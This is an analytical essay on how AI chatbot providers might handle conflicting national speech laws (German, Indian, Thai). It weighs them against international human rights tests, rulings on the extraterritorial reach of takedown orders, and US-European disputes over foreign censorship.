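Even if a provider could match every request to the user's local law, it would still have to decide whether Thailand's law on insulting the king deserves the same obedience as Germany's law on inciting hatred, and whether either law should affect a user in Toronto. Human rights law offers a test of whether a speech law is legitimate. Courts have ruled on how far such laws reach abroad, mostly in cases about search engines and social networks.

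### The tests in human rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions. It must be set out in a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids (legality). It must aim to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals (legitimate aim). And it must be necessary for that aim and no harsher than the aim requires (necessity).

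Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States joined the treaty in 1992 but rejected any duty under this article to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

The treaty doesn't say when hateful speech becomes incitement. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in 2012, lists six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime:

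1. the social and political context
2. the speaker's position or influence
3. the speaker's intent
4. the content and form of the speech
5. its extent, including how public it was and how many people it reached
6. the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was

A court can hear evidence on all six Rabat factors. A model asked for the slur joke can assess the content and form, but it usually has to guess who the speaker is, what they intend and how many people will read the joke. The factors are therefore much better for judging a country's law than for deciding a single request.

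Europe has its own human rights treaty and court. In Handyside v. United Kingdom (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression also covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with frank advice on sex. He still lost, because the court left British authorities a "margin of appreciation" to decide what public morals required. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, rejected such a margin in its General Comment No. 34 (2011). The two systems agree that offence alone can't justify a ban, but the European one gives governments more room to set different limits.

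### Three laws under the tests

| Condition | German incitement law | Indian caste-slur law | Thai law on insulting the monarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Mostly met, though "public peace" is vague | Met | Doubtful, because "insults" has no clear limit |
| Legitimate aim | Met, and Article 20 requires much of it | Met, as protection of others' rights | Partly met, since a king also has a reputation |
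| Necessity | Met for incitement, disputed for Holocaust denial | Arguable for the ban, doubtful for the prison term | Not met |

Section 130 of Germany's criminal code does best because its core offence, incitement against national, racial or religious groups, is close to what Article 20 requires states to prohibit. The words must also be capable of disturbing the public peace, which partly covers Rabat's likelihood factor, although the harm needn't be imminent. The section also prohibits attacks on human dignity without requiring incitement, so Germany has to justify that part under Article 19 instead.

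Germany's ban on Holocaust denial is more contested. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34, laws that punish opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But in Faurisson v. France (1996), the committee had accepted the conviction of an academic who denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill people, reasoning that his statements could strengthen antisemitism. The European Court of Human Rights gives Holocaust denial almost no protection, but in Perinçek v. Switzerland (2015) it ruled that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's rights by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". A provider could therefore cite respectable legal authority either for following the German ban or for declining to follow it.

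India's ban on abusing Dalits by caste name punishes insults to individuals, even when they do not incite anyone or make violence likely. It would fail as an incitement law under the Rabat factors, but its purpose is to protect people who have long been humiliated and excluded with such words. Its wording is also fairly precise. Its weak point is the minimum penalty of six months in prison, because the UN committee says that prison is never appropriate even for defamation.

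A provider can refuse to write a caste insult without resolving that doubt, since refusing doesn't send anyone to prison. A country's rule about what people may say can be reasonable even if the punishment for breaking it is too harsh. The penalty matters much more if the police ask the provider for the user's name.

Thailand's lèse-majesté law fails the necessity test because it imposes sentences of three to 15 years for words that needn't threaten anyone. General Comment No. 34 expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws and adds that penalties shouldn't be harsher solely because of who the target is. The Thai law also covers threats against the king, which any country may punish and most providers already prohibit. A provider could therefore refuse to write a threat against the king but still write the satirical verse.

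The principle about penalties raises doubts about some democracies' laws too. Germany's section 188, for example, sets a longer maximum sentence for insulting politicians than for insulting other people, although Germany can reply that the section also requires likely harm to their public work. The Oversight Board cites UNESCO's finding that defamation is still a crime in 160 countries. A provider that ignored every law a human rights lawyer could criticise would be in conflict with most of the governments it deals with.

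### What companies should do when law and rights conflict

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 23, companies should obey applicable law and, when it conflicts with human rights, "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". Under the official commentary, a company should respect rights as far as it can in the circumstances and be able to show what it did. The principles aren't legally binding on companies and don't tell them to break the law.

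If a provider were told to stop its chatbot from satirising the Thai king, this would mean insisting on a written order, reading it narrowly and challenging it in court if possible. If the provider still has to comply, it can have the chatbot refuse to write the satire only for users in Thailand, and keep answering their questions about the law itself. The Oversight Board similarly describes geoblocking as a less restrictive way for social networks to comply with laws that violate human rights, because the content stays available elsewhere.

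The Board also draws on Principle 19, under which companies should address harm linked to them through business relationships. A provider whose model powers other companies' products should therefore help those companies understand when government pressure influences the model's answers. The Board suggests putting this information in the standard documents that providers publish with each model.

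The Board found that models refused to criticise repressive governments more often than other governments. It then called on AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output, whether those requests concern training, fine-tuning or the finished product, and to explain how they responded. It also said companies should publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law, and tell users which country and which restriction affected an answer.

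These proposals go further than OpenAI's promise to tell users what it has omitted for legal reasons, because the Board also wants notices about informal government pressure. If an official phones a provider to suggest that its model be more respectful of the king, a count of legal demands would not include the call. The Board had already asked Meta to publish separate figures for posts that governments reported under its own rules and posts they reported under national law. A similar rule for chatbots would have to cover officials' conversations with providers about training, where a single change can affect every user.

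### Whether companies should judge legislatures

A San Francisco provider that follows German law but not Thai law is deciding which countries' laws deserve to be obeyed. Its staff are unelected, may know little about Thailand, and have an interest in judging the laws of large markets legitimate. This is a serious objection, particularly from countries where people remember foreign companies exercising power over them.

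Supporters of the human rights test can reply that a provider can't avoid the choice, because a company that enforces every law is choosing to help the Thai government suppress satire. The test at least lets the company rely on outside judgements. The UN committee that monitors a treaty Thailand has joined has already criticised such laws, so the company can decline to enforce the Thai law without forming its own view of monarchy. The law also stays in force, and Thailand can still block the service and prosecute people who post the verse.

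The reply doesn't work for every country. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not joined the Covenant, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a provider can't hold those governments to its terms. The Guiding Principles apply to companies wherever they operate, but a government that rejects the underlying treaty is unlikely to find that persuasive.

The reply is also much weaker when human rights bodies disagree about a law. A provider that ignored Germany's ban on Holocaust denial would be putting one committee's general statement above the judgments of a democratic parliament, the European court and the committee itself in an earlier decision. The objection would be fair against a provider that used the test to reject every law it disliked. The test is most defensible when a provider uses it only to identify clear failures, such as the Thai law, and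 leaves disputed cases to democratic legislatures.

### Four cases about national law abroad

A provider that accepts a law as legitimate must still decide which users it should affect. The French order against Yahoo in 2000 was an early test of this question. Two groups, the anti-racist organisation LICRA and a Jewish students' union, sued because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. The Paris court ordered Yahoo to block users in France from those auctions and from any other Yahoo service that defended Nazism or denied Nazi crimes. The court threatened a fine of 100,000 francs for each day of delay, but it didn't order Yahoo to change what Americans saw.

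In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions for everyone, but denied that the French order was the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. It won at first, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without deciding whether the First Amendment protected Yahoo.

The Yahoo case is the closest of the four to a dispute about a chatbot, because the order covered a whole category of content and not just particular items. A French court could order a provider to stop its model from writing Holocaust denial for users in France, and the provider couldn't expect to avoid the order by arguing that its servers are in California. Yahoo's response also shows how a national order can lead a company to adopt a worldwide rule that no court required.

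Google v. CNIL (2019) concerned the right of Europeans to have certain results removed from searches for their name. France's data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such results worldwide. The EU's highest court ruled that EU law required removal only within the EU, partly because many other countries balance privacy against public information differently. But it added that EU law didn't prohibit a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing these interests. The ruling suggests that a chatbot will normally need to refuse only users in the EU, but doesn't guarantee it.

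A week later the same court decided Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland, which concerned a post calling an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf". Facebook had already blocked the post in Austria. The court allowed Austria to order its removal worldwide, subject to international law. An order could also cover identical posts by other people, and "equivalent" posts that conveyed essentially the same message. To limit the burden on Facebook, an order could cover equivalent posts only if Facebook could find them without making its own legal assessment, for example with automated search tools.

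An order to block equivalent insults is difficult to apply to a language model, which rarely words an insult the same way twice. A filter could stop a chatbot from calling the politician a corrupt oaf and could catch a few close variants. But an order against anything equally insulting would require the legal assessment that the court said Facebook need not make. That limit might not apply to the chatbot's provider, because the ruling interpreted a law that protects companies hosting other people's words. If courts treat a chatbot's words as the provider's own, as a Hamburg court did with Grok's, they could order the provider to prevent a broader range of answers.

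The Australian case concerned violent footage rather than insults. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing video of the attack. X blocked them in Australia, but eSafety argued this wasn't enough because Australians could get around the block with a VPN. The Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from users everywhere, then refused in May to extend the order. Justice Geoffrey Kennett accepted that worldwide removal would be the most effective way to protect Australians, but held that the law required only reasonable steps. He thought courts in other countries, and probably American ones in particular, would refuse to enforce a worldwide order. eSafety dropped the case in June.

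The reasoning in the Australian case supports localised refusals even when some users get around them. If a court accepts an imperfect block on an existing video, it should also accept one on a verse the chatbot hasn't yet written. But this helps only a provider that can confine a refusal to one country. If the provider trained the refusal into the model, it in effect applies that country's law worldwide, and no judge has considered whether that is reasonable.

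### American resistance to foreign speech rules

The US government now treats the spread of one country's speech rules to other countries as a foreign policy problem. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (May 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents. Time reported in *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media 'Censorship'* that Rubio specifically objected to demands that American platforms adopt global moderation policies.

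Rubio's announcement mentioned foreign officials, but an internal memo also applied the policy to any foreign national "complicit in" censorship and their immediate family, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026). The State Department first used the policy abroad in July 2025, when it revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues and relatives.

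On 21 August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put pressure on the companies themselves by sending them a letter. CyberInsider lists Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X among the recipients, and all four offer chatbots. The letter relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Besides arguing that Americans don't expect such censorship, the FTC argues that companies may deceive consumers further if they don't prominently disclose that a foreign government prompted a policy. It also argues that applying a country's speech rules to consumers outside that country may be unfair, a claim that wouldn't depend on deception.

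The letter covers "expected demands" as well as actual ones, and its warning about uniform global policies is directed at the default of applying the strictest country's law everywhere. It contains no objection to a company applying German law only to users in Germany. The privacy association IAPP calls these uses of section 5 novel legal theories, and a letter from the chairman can't establish that a court would accept them.

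In December, after the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. The fine was for breaching transparency rules, not for failing to remove speech. The five were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, who lead groups that study online hate and disinformation; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps targets of online abuse. Rubio also declared Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident, deportable.

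The American side's best example is a letter Breton sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned of penalties if X didn't curb illegal content. Trump was then a presidential candidate, so a European official appeared to be threatening a company over an American political conversation. But the Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with its president, and X never received a penalty for the interview.

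US pressure continued in 2026. In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, the State Department promised to counter censorship of Americans with visa and financial sanctions. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) said that the Commission had pressed platforms at more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020. In April, the committee's *New Report Reveals the Extent of the Brazilian Censorship Regime's Threat* (2026) argued that Brazilian orders target speech inside the United States and force companies to comply or stop operating in Brazil.

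Trade became another source of pressure in July, when US lawmakers asked President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Services Act and a related competition law (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Trump then said that the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices over what he considered unfair fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

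A coalition of technology researchers, whose members include the groups that Ahmed and Melford lead, sued over the visa policy in March 2026. On 14 July the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy in a preliminary ruling, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech because of its viewpoint. The judge also found that the policy was already discouraging research. One British academic at an American university had begun to censor her own writing and public speaking, according to the extracts in Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026). *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page by the Knight Institute, which helps represent the researchers, lists continuing arguments over exactly what the suspension covers.

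The policy could have affected AI companies' own staff. In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for the H-1B visa, which technology companies often use, had worked in content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety. A German lawyer whom a provider hired in California to keep its model within German law would have had that kind of experience.

### The European and British replies

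The European Commission (2025) strongly condemned the visa bans and asserted the EU's "sovereign right to regulate economic activity". French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans "intimidation and coercion", as Fortune (2025) reported. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that the Digital Services Act "has absolutely no extraterritorial reach", according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*.

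The Daily Herald's *EU warns of possible action after the US bars 5 Europeans* reports that Britain joined the criticism. The British government accepted that every country sets its own visa rules, but said it supported the laws and institutions that keep the most harmful content off the internet. Britain's position on reach is similar to France's. The Online Safety Act applies to foreign companies with a significant number of UK users, but requires them to protect only users in the UK.

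Kaye (2026), a former UN expert on freedom of expression, rejects the American accusation altogether in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*. Kaye argues that European governments were responding to a decade in which neo-Nazis and other far-right groups used social media to stir up hatred and violence against minorities.

Both sides overstate their case. Barrot is right that the Act doesn't tell platforms what to show Americans. But EU law lets national courts order worldwide removal, and TikTok, in an internal document, attributed changes in its global rules mainly to the Act. The American government has evidence that European law affects what some Americans can post, but much less evidence that European officials intended this. The government responded by punishing researchers and charity workers for what they said and published, which is also hard to reconcile with its own principles.

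### One refusal under pressure from both sides

Suppose a German court rules that a chatbot's vulgar roast of a government minister is an unlawful insult, and orders the provider to prevent that roast and equivalent ones. A user in Ohio then asks for the same roast, which the provider's own rules allow.

If the provider stops its model from roasting the minister in every country, the Ohio user loses lawful speech because of a German court. Under the FTC's theory, this may be unfair, and may also be deceptive if the provider doesn't explain the refusal. If the provider refuses only users in Germany, it has a good defense against the FTC. But the Ohio user can post the roast on a social network where Germans will read it, and the minister can ask the court for a worldwide order. If the provider ignores the court, it faces penalties in Germany, which the American government might treat as an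 attack on an American company.

An honest notice can help with one government and cause trouble with another. If the chatbot mistakes the Ohio user for someone in Germany and says it is refusing because of German law, it meets the FTC's demand for disclosure, but the user can screenshot the notice as evidence that an American company applied foreign speech law to an American.

The Holocaust-denial text creates less conflict, because a provider whose own rules ban it can tell the FTC that it would refuse the user in Ohio regardless of German law. This defence is much stronger if the provider published the rule before any European government asked for it, which gives companies another reason to record such requests.

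After the FTC's letter, the law firm Skadden advised companies that American and European requirements were competing and contradictory. But a provider that can separate European from American users can usually satisfy both sets of requirements on refusals, because European regulators mostly want action in Europe and the FTC objects to effects on Americans. This doesn't work if a court insists on a worldwide order, or if the refusal is built into a model that anyone can download. Separating users also doesn't protect a provider from disputes over fines, since Washington objected to X's fine even though it was for breaking European rules in Europe.
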